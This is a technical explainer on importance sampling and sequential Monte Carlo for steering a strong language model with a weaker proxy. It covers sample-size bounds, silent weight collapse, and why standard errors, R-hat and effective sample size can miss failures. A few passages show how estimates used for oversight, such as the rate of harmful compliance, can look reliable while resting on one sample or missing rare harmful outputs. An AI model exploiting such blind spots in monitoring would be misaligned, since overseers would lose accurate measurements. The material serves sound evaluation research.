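The relation between divergence and variance also holds for individual tokens when the models are close. Felicio (2026) shows in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that for a small change to a model, the KL divergence at one position is about half the variance of the change in log-probabilities. Experiments that added random noise to model weights confirmed this up to about 0.25 nats.

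An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis allows an exact check of the log-normal model. It amounts to two language models that can write only heads or tails, where the strong model writes heads 70% of the time and the proxy 50%. Over 100 tosses, the divergence is 8.2 nats. The log-normal model predicts a median weight of 0.00027, and the true value is 0.00016. It predicts a 2.1% chance of a weight of 1 or more, and the true chance is 1.8%. For the mean squared weight, it predicts 14 million, but the true value is 2.8 million. The log-normal model therefore describes ordinary samples well here, but its figures for the extreme tail are only rough.

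The normal approximation may fit real text less well than it fits coin tosses. Felicio found that on GSM8K problems most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. A 200-token solution may then behave like a sum of a few dozen terms or fewer, and the approximation is least accurate in the upper tail.

### When the weights outvote the reward

In ETS-IS, the logarithm of a rollout's contribution to its candidate's value is $\log w + r/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the reward term is either 0 or 10. The standard deviation of $\log w$ is $s$. At 0.05 nats per token, $s$ reaches 10 when a rollout has 1,000 tokens, which might suggest that the reward term dominates in shorter rollouts.

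A successful rollout doesn't reliably contribute more than the failed ones, because the program compares many rollouts. Suppose that 45 rollouts of 200 tokens (15 candidates with three each) have independent log-normal weights unrelated to their scores. Any one failed rollout then has a 5.7% chance of contributing more than any one successful rollout. If only one of the 45 succeeds, at least one of the 44 failures has a larger contribution 48% of the time.

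When several rollouts succeed, only their weights distinguish them, and in this illustration the weights of two successful rollouts differ by a factor of at least 71 half of the time. This noise can obscure the signal, which is much smaller than 10. If completions from one candidate succeed twice as often as completions from another, its value is about twice as high, a difference of 0.69 in the logarithm. The log weight of a single rollout has that much spread after only five tokens. Lowering $\lambda$ would widen the gap between success and failure, but it would not make successful rollouts easier to compare.

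These figures assume that the weights are independent of the texts' quality. In practice, texts to which the strong model assigns a higher probability than the proxy does may also be correct more often. A program could then benefit from noisy weights for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the value estimate.

### How many samples are enough

The rule that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient comes from two bounds that Chatterjee and Diaconis prove. Let $n = e^{\mathrm{KL} + t}$ with $t \ge 0$. Then the average error of the plain estimate satisfies

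$$\mathbb{E}\big|\hat{V}_{\text{plain}} - V\big| \le \|f\| \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(\log w(x) > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)} \right)$$

where $V$ is the true value and $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square score under the strong model. In the other direction, if $n = e^{\mathrm{KL} - t}$, the average raw weight is unlikely to come near its expected value of 1:

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ge 1 - \delta\right) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(\log w(x) \le \mathrm{KL} - t/2\big)}{1 - \delta}$$

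Both bounds become small only when $t$ is large compared with the spread of $\log w$ on the strong model's texts. The rule therefore requires this spread to be small compared with the divergence. Long texts tend to meet this condition because the spread grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the divergence grows as $T$. When the divergence is 10 nats, the spread is 4.5, so the condition holds only loosely.

A companion theorem covers the self-normalised estimate, and its converse shows that the estimate can be badly wrong for small batches. In the 10-nat illustration, suppose a batch has three rollouts, and a text scores 1 if its weight is at most 257 and 0 otherwise. Texts that score 1 make up 16% of what the strong model writes, so the true average score is 0.16. The theorem implies that the self-normalised estimate will be exactly 1 in at least 98.8% of batches, because the proxy almost never writes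 the other texts.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the two bounds with a single exact condition. They consider a sequence of increasingly hard problems, such as longer and longer texts. Their result implies that the average raw weight converges to 1 if and only if $w(x)/n$ tends to zero in probability when the strong model writes $x$. In other words, the batch size $n$ must be much larger than the weight of almost any text the strong model is likely to write.

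This settles the range of batch sizes that the earlier theorem left open, roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}-s}$ to $e^{\mathrm{KL}+s}$ in the log-normal case. A batch of size $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}+cs}$ is not enough for any constant $c$, because a fixed share of the strong model's texts has weights above $n$. Instead, $\log n - \mathrm{KL}$ has to grow faster than $s$. In the illustration, at $n = e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, half of the strong model's texts have weights above $n$, and about 92% of batches contain none of them. The raw weights in those batches average about 0.5 instead of 1. Reducing the share of texts with weights above $n$ to 5% takes about 34 million rollouts.

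Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, when estimating the probability of an event $A$, the required number of samples depends on the divergence from the strong model's distribution *restricted to $A$* to the proxy's distribution. In the earlier example with a weight of 50, restricting the rule to texts of D's kind raises the required number of samples from about 1.2 to 1,000, the average number of rollouts the proxy needs to write one such text.

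### Why variance asks for more

A more traditional method sets the sample size from the variance of the weights. In the log-normal model, the mean squared weight is $e^{s^2}$, the square of $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For the 200-token illustration, that means 485 million samples instead of 22,026. Reducing the typical error in the average weight to 10% would take a hundred times more, about 49 billion.

Because of the squaring, half of the mean squared weight comes from texts with weights above $e^{30} \approx 10^{13}$. These make up only about four in a million of the strong model's texts, so leaving them out would barely change the average weight. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2022) gives an example of this. To fill in numbers, suppose a weight of 10 accounts for 99% of the average and a weight of one million for the other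 1%, while all other samples have a weight of 0. About 1,000 samples give a typical error of 10% in the average weight, because roughly 99 of them have a weight of 10. The variance calculation gives a million samples for the same error. $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 11, which is too few, but it is closer to 1,000 than a million is on the logarithmic scale to which the theorem applies.

However, the variance calculation sometimes gives a lower rollout count than the explicit bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis. For an average error of 0.1 in the illustration, the bound requires about $2 \times 10^{15}$ rollouts, some 40,000 times more than the variance calculation. At 0.05 nats per token, the bound requires fewer rollouts only beyond about 1,070 tokens, where both require around $10^{48}$. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best constants, and Cérou and colleagues warn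 that the estimates are "quite inaccurate for non-asymptotic practical purpose". The theorem is most useful for showing how fast the required number of rollouts grows with length.

The larger number of samples also matters when the score depends on rare texts. If the texts with a weight of one million are the harmful ones, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss them, and the estimated rate of harm will be 0% instead of 1%. A developer cannot easily measure the variance from the batch either, since Chatterjee and Diaconis show that such an estimate can be small long before the average has converged.

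### How far apart real models are

The closest measurements of divergence per token come from comparing a model with compressed copies of itself. Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, scoring each copy and its original on the same texts. When the model's parameters were simply rounded, the median divergence was 0.0009 nats per token at 8 bits per parameter, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits. Over 200 tokens, that comes to 0.18, 21.6 and 68 nats. Under the log-normal model, an 8-bit proxy would keep about 70% of its samples effective, while a 4-bit proxy would need $e^{21.6}$ rollouts, or more than two billion.

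An 8-bit copy is therefore a much safer proxy than the 0.05-nat model in the illustration, but it is only worth using if it runs faster than the original. Li and colleagues considered compressed models for ETS-IS but chose a smaller Qwen3 model because compression didn't make the model faster at the scale of their experiments.

Small and large models of one family are harder to place on this scale. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, measured the divergence between the 9-billion- and 0.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and between two sizes of Llama 3.2. They plot it per character, so that languages with different tokenisation are comparable, and give no figure per token. But they also study speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects each of them, and the acceptance rate gives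 a lower bound. If the large model accepts a share $\alpha$ of the drafted tokens, Pinsker's inequality implies

$$\text{KL per token} \ge 2(1-\alpha)^2$$

An acceptance rate of 80% implies a divergence of at least 0.08 nats per token, or 16 nats over 200 tokens. Any rate of 84% or lower guarantees at least the 0.05 nats per token used in the illustration. But a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because the models can still diverge greatly at a few tokens.

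Acceptance rates also vary by language, so one figure per model pair is not enough. In Paudel and colleagues' tests, larger Qwen drafters had higher acceptance rates in every language. Languages with less text on the web tended to have higher divergences and lower acceptance rates, though the correlation was moderate for divergence and weaker for stories than for translations. A developer who checks a proxy only on English text could badly underestimate how uneven its weights become in Yoruba or Guarani.

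The chi-square estimates of Geuter and colleagues for single reasoning steps give a rough estimate of the divergence over a complete solution. Under the log-normal model, $\chi^2 + 1 = e^{s^2}$, so their averages of 1.48 (Qwen2.5-Math pair) and 3.91 (Qwen3 pair) correspond to about 0.45 and 0.80 nats per step. Over 13 steps, about the length of the Qwen2.5-Math pair's solutions, the totals would be about 6 and 10 nats. These figures could be too high, because averaging the chi-square values before converting them overstates a typical step, or too low, because drafts from the proxy can miss the largest weights. Still, they suggest that the 10 nats used in the illustration is plausible for a whole solution.

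Even two versions of the same model can drift too far apart for weights to correct the difference. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, using weighted texts from a version up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell slowly at first, then abruptly. The divergence then rose rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, although the method capped every weight at 8. Each bad update pushes the versions further apart, so the collapse reflects a feedback loop in training as well as text length.

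### Weighting one step at a time

GSI avoids most of the problem because each weight covers a single reasoning step. Once the program chooses a step, it adds the step to both models' prompts and doesn't use that weight in later choices. About 40% of a large batch of drafts is effective when the chi-square divergence is 1.48, and about 20% when it is 3.91. If the mean squared weight were the same at each step, a single weight for a 13-step solution would have a mean square of $2.48^{13} \approx 134{,}000$ for the better-matched pair of models (divergence 1.48), so the effective fraction would be less than one in a hundred thousand.

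The noise in the weights is also smaller relative to the reward. Under the log-normal model, $\log w$ for one step has a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math pair and 1.3 for the Qwen3 pair, while GSI's reward term has a range of 20. Ordinary noise in the weights therefore affects which draft is chosen only when the drafts' rewards are close.

The errors add up across steps instead of multiplying. If the divergence from the target is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the total for a 13-step solution is at most $13\epsilon$.

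Dividing the answer into blocks doesn't help ETS-IS in the same way, because each rollout still continues to the end of the answer and its weight covers everything after the candidate block. For a 512-token answer in four blocks, the rollouts for the first three choices are 384, 256 and 128 tokens long. At 0.05 nats per token, the chance that at least one of a candidate's three rollouts has a weight of 1 or more is 0.3%, 2% and 11% respectively. The weights are therefore least reliable for the first block, which shapes the rest of the answer.

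A program could also keep the full rollout and weight it by only its first $m$ tokens. The estimate is then unbiased for a different quantity, the expected score if the strong model writes the first $m$ tokens and the proxy writes the rest. A small $m$ keeps the weights even but leaves most of the proxy's bias, and a large $m$ does the opposite.

Even with short steps, a single proxy may rarely write what the strong model would. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, extend GSI to drafts from several small models. They use the balance heuristic, which they prove optimal for their error bounds. It divides the strong model's probability by the average of the drafters' probabilities, weighted by how many drafts each contributes. With $J$ drafters that contribute equally, a draft's weight is at most $J$ times what it would be under the drafter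 most likely to write it. A step therefore gets an extreme weight only if every drafter is far less likely than the strong model to write it. With the same total number of drafts, the mixture was competitive with a single well-tuned drafter.

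## Why a collapsed estimate gives no warning

When the weights collapse in a program that steers with weighted rollouts, the numbers that could reveal it can all look ordinary: the estimates, their standard errors, the candidates' probabilities, the weights at later steps and eventually a benchmark score.

### The heavy samples are usually missing

When two models are far apart, most batches contain no heavy sample. In the coin-tossing example, each sequence has 100 tosses, and the strong model writes heads 70% of the time and the proxy 50%. The strong model typically produces about 70 heads, and a sequence with exactly 70 has a weight of 3,745. But the proxy writes 70 or more heads in only about four of every 100,000 sequences.

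Suppose every sequence scores 1, so the true value is 1 and the plain estimate is the average weight. In 91% of batches of 1,000 sequences, no sequence has more than 68 heads, and the estimates from these batches average 0.37. The other 9% of batches average about 7.6. The plain estimate is usually far too low. The self-normalised estimate can be wrong in either direction, because it in effect assigns the missing texts the average score of the texts the proxy wrote.

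The shortfall is much larger with three rollouts. In the 200-token illustration, where the models diverge by 10 nats, a candidate whose completions all succeed has a value of 22,026 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The estimate from three weighted rollouts is below 22 more than half the time.

When a batch contains no heavy samples, its weights also look more even. In the earlier example with a weight of 50, almost every batch of four has four equal weights, just as it would if the two models were identical.

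### The error bar comes from the same samples

A standard error ought to expose an unreliable average, but the program has to estimate it from the batch. For the plain estimate, the usual variance estimate is

$$v_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 f_i^2 - \frac{\hat{V}_{\text{plain}}^2}{n}$$

and a common test for convergence is to keep sampling until $v_n$ falls below some tolerance $\epsilon$.

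In about 41% of the coin-tossing batches, no sequence has more than 65 heads. The average weight in these batches is 0.16. Their estimated standard error is about 0.06, but the true standard deviation of the estimate over many batches is 53. Chatterjee and Diaconis plot the estimated standard deviation for the same pair of distributions and find that it stays fairly small at all sample sizes up to a million, whatever the actual error.

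They also prove that the test is flawed in general. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a batch size

$$n \le \epsilon^{-2}\, 2^{\,1+\epsilon^{-3}} \quad \text{at which} \quad \Pr(v_n < \epsilon) \ge 1 - 4\epsilon$$

The result holds for any two models and any score whose root-mean-square value under the strong model is at most 1. The limit on $n$ depends only on $\epsilon$, but an accurate estimate can require arbitrarily many samples. If the two models are sufficiently mismatched, the test will therefore probably pass before the estimate is accurate.

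A counting argument, given here for scores of 1, explains why the limit doesn't depend on the models. Weights far below $n$ add almost nothing to $v_n$, because the formula divides their squares by $n^2$. Weights far above $n$ almost never appear in a batch of $n$, because the proxy's average weight is 1. So $v_n$ is likely to be large only if texts with weights of roughly $n$ make up a noticeable share of what the strong model writes. These shares add up to 1 across all sizes of weight, so among enough widely spaced batch sizes, at least one must have a negligible share, and the test probably passes at that size. The number of sizes needed depends only on the tolerance.

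The theorem is less useful as a practical warning. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{303}$ samples. At 0.05 nats per token, only texts longer than about 14,000 tokens would need that many. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the theorem a "conceptual proof" and leave open whether the limit can be lowered. For rollouts of a few hundred tokens, the coin-tossing example is better evidence. Chatterjee and Diaconis also point out that a small $v_n$ is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, and they expect KL divergence estimates from the same samples to fail in a similar way.

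They have no corresponding proof for self-normalised estimates, but the table of four rollouts in the first section illustrates a related problem. The usual standard error for a self-normalised estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,(f_i - \hat{V}_{\text{self}})^2}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Rollout D has 94% of the total weight. When it scores 0, the estimate is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04, but the true value is 0.475. When it scores 1, the estimate is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.03, but the true value is 0.525. The standard error is small because the estimate is close to D's score, so even multiplying D's deviation from the estimate by its large weight gives a small number. The standard error therefore shrinks as one rollout's share of the weight approaches 100%. If every rollout in the batch has the same score, the standard error is exactly zero.

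### A diagnostic can't react to texts that nobody drew

Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proves a related result for the independence Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which also takes its drafts from a fixed proxy but moves between them instead of weighting them. From its current text $x$, the sampler moves to a new draft $y$ with probability $\min(1, w(y)/w(x))$ and otherwise stays at $x$ for another step. The estimate is the ordinary average over all steps. People often check for convergence by running several chains and computing R-hat, which compares variation between chains with variation within them. A value near 1 means the chains agree.

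Let $B$ be a set of texts that the proxy rarely writes. Imagine an alternative strong model that differs from the real one on $B$ but has the same weights elsewhere, up to a constant factor. If no draft falls in $B$, every chain makes exactly the same moves for both models, because the moves depend only on ratios of weights. Any diagnostic computed from the output then gives the same result for both. Brown turns this into a lower bound:

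$$\Pr(\text{pass, all chains wrong}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{alt}}(\text{pass}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{alt}}(\text{some chain wrong}) - \big[1 - (1 - q(B))^M\big]$$

The subscript marks probabilities under the alternative model, $q(B)$ is the probability that the proxy generates a text in $B$, and $M$ is the total number of drafts. An estimate is "wrong" if it differs from its own model's true value by more than a chosen margin. The two models' true values must be far enough apart for the comparison to matter.

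Suppose half of the strong model's texts are of a kind that the proxy writes only once in 10,000 texts. Four chains of 100 drafts each have a 96% chance of never drawing one. If these texts all score 1 and half of the others do, the true value is 0.75. If the chains miss them, they agree on about 0.5 and pass the R-hat check. Brown proves that in a sequence of problems where the proxy becomes less and less likely to reach $B$, the probability of such a false pass tends to 1 for any R-hat threshold above 1.

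The same reasoning applies to self-normalised importance sampling, which also depends only on ratios of weights. In the example, every weight the program computes is about 0.5 instead of 1, and normalising hides the difference. Switching to the Metropolis–Hastings sampler doesn't avoid the need for many samples. Brown finds that the sampler needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ steps when the log weights cluster around their average, which matches Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for importance sampling.

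### A choice always comes out

In ETS-IS, dividing by the total cancels errors that all candidates share. But if the proxy covers one candidate's completions better than another's, the resulting probabilities reflect that difference.

Suppose there are two candidates for the next block of a solution. After candidate A, the strong model finishes the problem with algebra 90% of the time, while the proxy does so 1% of the time. A rollout that uses algebra therefore has a weight of 90, and any other has a weight of $0.10/0.99 \approx 0.101$. After candidate B, the two models behave identically and every weight is 1. Completions of A succeed 80% of the time whatever the method, and completions of B succeed 40% of the time. There is a 97% chance that none of A's three rollouts uses algebra. A typical batch might then look like this:

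| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Correct probability of selection | 67% | 33% |
| Successful rollouts | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Weight of each rollout | 0.101 | 1 |
| Estimated value ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 2,225 | 7,343 |
| Actual probability of selection | 23% | 77% |

All three of A's rollouts succeed, yet the program is still more than three times as likely to choose B. Across all batches in which A's rollouts contain no algebra, it chooses A about 33% of the time on average. If the strong model wrote the rollouts, the figure would be 69%. The weights within each candidate are equal, so a check on either candidate alone finds nothing wrong.

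A's estimate is still unbiased. In the other 3% of batches, a rollout with a weight of 90 usually makes the estimate far too high. But those batches can't make up for the 97%, because the probability of selecting A can't exceed 1, however large its estimate becomes.

A collapsed estimate doesn't trigger a numerical error either. Programs usually store weights as logarithms and subtract the largest one before exponentiating. Even if every weight in a batch is below $10^{-13}$, the largest becomes 1 and the program draws a candidate as usual.

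### Resampling resets the weights

Some methods avoid giving a whole text one enormous weight by correcting the samples as they grow. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) maintains a population of $N$ partial texts and repeats four steps:

1. It extends every text by one or more tokens.
2. It multiplies each text's weight by a factor for the new tokens, such as their importance weight or a reward.
3. If the weights have become too uneven (often, if the effective sample size is below $N/2$), it draws $N$ texts from the population with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
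4. It gives the texts it has drawn equal weights of $1/N$ and returns to step 1.

Step 3, *resampling*, copies texts with large weights and deletes those with small ones, which concentrates computation on the texts that currently look best. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa et al., 2026) uses this procedure to generate a strong model's text faster. A proxy drafts blocks of tokens and the strong model scores them. Because the goal is only to speed up generation, the weights are the same ratios as in ETS-IS, without a reward.

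Suppose the four rollouts in the first section's table were partial texts with the same weights. Their effective sample size is 1.1. Resampling raises it to 4.0, the maximum, but there is a 79% chance that all four texts are now copies of D. A monitor that reads the weights after resampling would show no problem. The copies diverge as the program extends them, but they still share everything written before resampling.

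Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, measure this loss by counting *lineages*, the original texts that still have descendants in the population. If lineage $\rho$ has a share $w_\rho$ of the total weight, the expected number of lineages after resampling is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^+] = \sum_{\rho} \big(1 - (1 - w_\rho)^N\big)$$

while the effective sample size always returns to $N$. Even if 16 unrelated texts have equal weights, only 10.3 of them survive on average. That particular loss is avoidable, since more even drawing schemes keep every text when the weights are equal.

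The losses accumulate over repeated resampling steps. Two texts that survive a step have the same parent with a probability of 1 divided by the effective sample size just before that step. If the effective sample size is 4 out of 16 before each step, then after 12 steps two randomly chosen texts have roughly a $1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 97\%$ chance of sharing an ancestor, even though the effective sample size was 16 after each step.

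Ahmadi and colleagues tested two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens several at a time instead of writing from left to right. Each run used 16 texts of up to 256 tokens, in blocks of 32 tokens. The table compares standard resampling with their method, LP-SMC. Before resampling, LP-SMC raises any weight below 1/16 of the largest to that level, and its resampling returns unequal weights instead of resetting them. "Solvable" is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 final texts is correct.

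| Model and benchmark | Surviving lineages: standard | LP-SMC | Solvable: standard | LP-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 | 10.0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH-500 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 3.0 | 7.8 | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP (programming) | 10.4 | 13.5 | 55.6% | 58.7% |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 4.4 | 78.5% | 89.9% |
| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 44.2% | 58.8% |
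| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 1.3 | 4.7 | 49.4% | 75.0% |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 1.9 | 5.9 | 62.2% | 70.8% |

With Dream-7B on GSM8K, all the final texts in nearly every standard run descended from a single ancestor. Counting different final texts would partly hide this loss of diversity. With LLaDA-1.5 on MATH-500, for instance, standard runs ended with an average of 6.9 different texts from only 2.7 lineages.

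Some of the lost lineages probably mattered. Of the GSM8K problems that LP-SMC could solve, 87% with LLaDA-1.5 and 96% with Dream-7B had a correct lineage that standard resampling would probably have deleted at some point, given its weight at the time. These figures are high partly because Ahmadi and colleagues use the correct lineage most at risk of deletion, at the point when its risk was highest. But keeping more lineages doesn't always make more problems solvable. With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, a more even drawing scheme raised the number of lineages from 5.2 to 6.2, but the share of solvable problems stayed at 90.8%.

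The weights in these runs come from the diffusion model's confidence in its own tokens, not from a comparison of two models, so the lineage counts can't predict how many lineages a given proxy would lose. But the formula applies to weights from any source. Emara and colleagues acknowledge that such losses may accumulate in their proxy-based method, since their error bound covers only one round, but they don't report lineage counts.

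The loss can be serious for an oversight estimate. Suppose a developer runs SMC with 16 texts to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request, and the first block determines whether it complies. If all 16 final texts descend from one ancestor, either all of them comply or none do. The developer then gets an estimate of 100% or 0% that appears to rest on 16 equally weighted samples that agree, but is effectively based on one sample.

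*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore diversity by rewriting the last blocks of some copies and accepting or rejecting each new version with a Metropolis–Hastings rule. The copies then differ again, but they still share their older text, so this step can't bring back a lineage that has died out.

### What the theory of particle filtering guarantees

Particle filtering is the family of methods to which SMC belongs. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse SMC when an imperfect process reward model supplies the values. They bound the total variation distance between the method's output and the correct target:

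$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_h^{*} \,\|\, \hat{\pi}_h)}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the true value can rise in one step. The distributions $\pi_h^{*}$ and $\hat{\pi}_h$ are the targets for partial texts under the true and the estimated values. With perfect values, $H = 8$ and $C = 2$, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 12,800 texts. Some dependence on length is unavoidable, because even with perfect values, standard SMC can need a number of texts that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{H}$.

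The guarantee applies to the average output over many independent runs. All $N$ survivors of one run can descend from a single ancestor while the average over runs is still close to the target, because different runs keep different ancestors. The guarantee is enough if the program needs one sampled text per run, but it gives much less assurance to someone who treats all $N$ survivors of one run as separate evidence.

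Golowich and colleagues tested the two conditions in this bound on a task where they could sample from the correct target directly. A small Qwen3 model wrote short stories under one prompt, and they used SMC to try to reproduce its output under another. The error in the output was larger when the values were less accurate and when the text from the two prompts differed more. They had to measure the inaccuracy of the values with the KL divergence because sampled estimates of the chi-square divergence varied too much.

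### Benchmark accuracy can hold up anyway

On mathematics problems, the connection between sampling error and success was much weaker. For ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the process reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones. A larger chi-square divergence, which should mean worse sampling, often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also miss some correct ones, which doesn't matter if one correct answer is enough. The sample is small, and the comparison uses the divergence in place of the sampling error itself, but the result is a clear reason not to treat accuracy as a test of the estimates.

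In ETS-IS, accuracy is also protected because the strong model writes every candidate. Even a random choice among them would be as accurate on average as the strong model's ordinary answers, so a complete failure of the estimates would lower accuracy by only about six points on average, and a partial failure by less. At 66% accuracy on a 500-problem benchmark, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in one run. The reward also helps even when the weights are wrong, since a successful rollout still counts far more than a failed one of equal weight.

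A collapsed population can score higher than a diverse one, depending on how the final text is chosen. Ahmadi and colleagues tested Dream-7B on GSM8K with standard resampling, which left about one surviving lineage, and with LP-SMC, which left more than four. When they chose the final text by the model's own confidence, accuracy was 77.6% with standard resampling and 70.6% with LP-SMC. When they used a separate reward model instead, the figures were 78.2% and 86.7%.

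Accuracy can also stay high when the proxy writes most of the text. In Emara and colleagues' method, the strong model adds only one token after each drafted block. Their baseline is exact speculative decoding, whose output follows the strong model's distribution. On GSM8K, with a one-billion-parameter Llama proxy and an eight-billion-parameter strong model, their method scored 81% and exact decoding 78%. But they chose the fastest configuration whose accuracy was at most three points below exact decoding's, so the selection partly explains the close match. When they allowed a loss of up to ten points, accuracy fell to 72%. In a separate comparison across sampling temperatures, the texts' negative log-likelihood under the strong model was about 5% higher than with exact decoding, a change in the distribution that accuracy doesn't measure.

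## Effective sample size as a monitor

Since the estimates and their error bars can look ordinary after a collapse, developers usually monitor the weights themselves. The standard measure is the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of rollouts $N$ when all weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the others. It takes almost no computation, and SMC programs already use it to decide when to resample. But the formula approximates a more specific quantity, and the steps of that approximation cause it to miss some failures.

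### From a variance ratio to a formula

The formula goes back to a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, fill in the steps that Kong left out. The starting point is a comparison between the self-normalised estimate and the plain average of $N$ rollouts from the strong model itself:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = N\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{V}_{\text{direct}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{V}_{\text{self}})}$$

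If an estimate from 100 weighted rollouts has ten times the variance of an estimate from 100 direct ones, the weighted rollouts are only as informative as ten direct rollouts. In practice, we can't compute this variance ratio because both variances depend on the unknown distribution of scores. The usual formula for effective sample size follows from the ratio in four steps if all rollouts are independent and come from one proxy.

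1. *Ignore the bias.* The self-normalised estimate is biased, so a fair comparison would use its mean squared error. Using the variance instead makes the ESS too high, especially in small batches.
2. *Treat the ratio as linear.* The self-normalised estimate divides one random sum by another. A standard large-sample approximation (the delta method) gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{V}_{\text{self}}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x)\,(f(x) - V)^2\big]$$

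3. *Treat the weights as unrelated to the scores.* Replacing the average of the product with the product of the averages, $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(f)$, makes the variance of the scores cancel. What remains is $N/\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w]$, which equals $N/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$, or $N/(1+\chi^2)$.
4. *Estimate the mean squared weight from the batch.* Dividing by the squared average weight allows for an unknown constant factor and produces the formula at the top.

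In 1994 Kong and two co-authors acknowledged that the error in step 3 is not guaranteed to be small. They liked the result because it does not depend on the score function. Elvira and colleagues take this independence as a sign that the approximation must be loose, since the same weighted samples can estimate one average well and another very badly.

### When the score matters

For scores of 0 or 1, the effect of step 3 is easy to calculate. Let $\bar{w}_1$ be the average weight of the strong model's texts that score 1, and $\bar{w}_0$ the average weight of those that score 0. Steps 1 and 2 alone lead to the left-hand expression, and adding step 3 leads to the right-hand one:

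$$\frac{N}{(1-V)\,\bar{w}_1 + V\,\bar{w}_0} \qquad\qquad \frac{N}{V\,\bar{w}_1 + (1-V)\,\bar{w}_0}$$

The two formulas agree when $V = 0.5$. When a score of 1 marks a rare harmful completion, the left-hand expression depends mostly on the weights of harmful completions, while the usual formula depends mostly on the weights of harmless ones. The table shows both for 10,000 proxy rollouts, assuming that all harmful completions have one weight and all harmless completions another.

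| Harmful share, strong model | Harmful share, proxy | Usual formula | Direct rollouts they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2,940 | 210 |
| 1% | 10% | 9,170 | 90,900 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,020 | 90,900 |

The first row is the earlier example with a weight of 50. About ten of the 10,000 rollouts are harmful, so the estimated rate of harm has a relative error of roughly 30%, but the formula gives an effective sample size of nearly 3,000. In the other two rows, the proxy writes harmful texts more often than the strong model does, so sampling from the proxy gives a more precise estimate of the rate of harm than direct sampling. The formula can't show this improvement because its result never exceeds $N$. In the last row, the result implies that 90% of the rollouts were wasted, although the estimate is about three times as precise as one from 10,000 direct rollouts.

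Elvira and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of error by estimating the mean of a standard normal target from batches of 4, 16 and 256 samples drawn from a normal proxy. When the proxy has the right spread but the wrong mean, the formula always overstates the true ESS, and the gap widens with the mismatch. In large batches, the overstatement is a factor of $1 + m^2$ for a proxy shifted by $m$ standard deviations, or tenfold for a shift of 3. When the proxy has the right mean but too wide a spread, the formula can understate the true ESS. For a proxy with twice the target's standard deviation, it gives about $0.66N$ in large batches, when the true value is about $1.16N$. They point out that this contradicts a common belief among practitioners that a low ESS always means failure.

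At the lower end, the true ESS can be zero, because the weighted estimate can have infinite variance. The formula never falls below 1.

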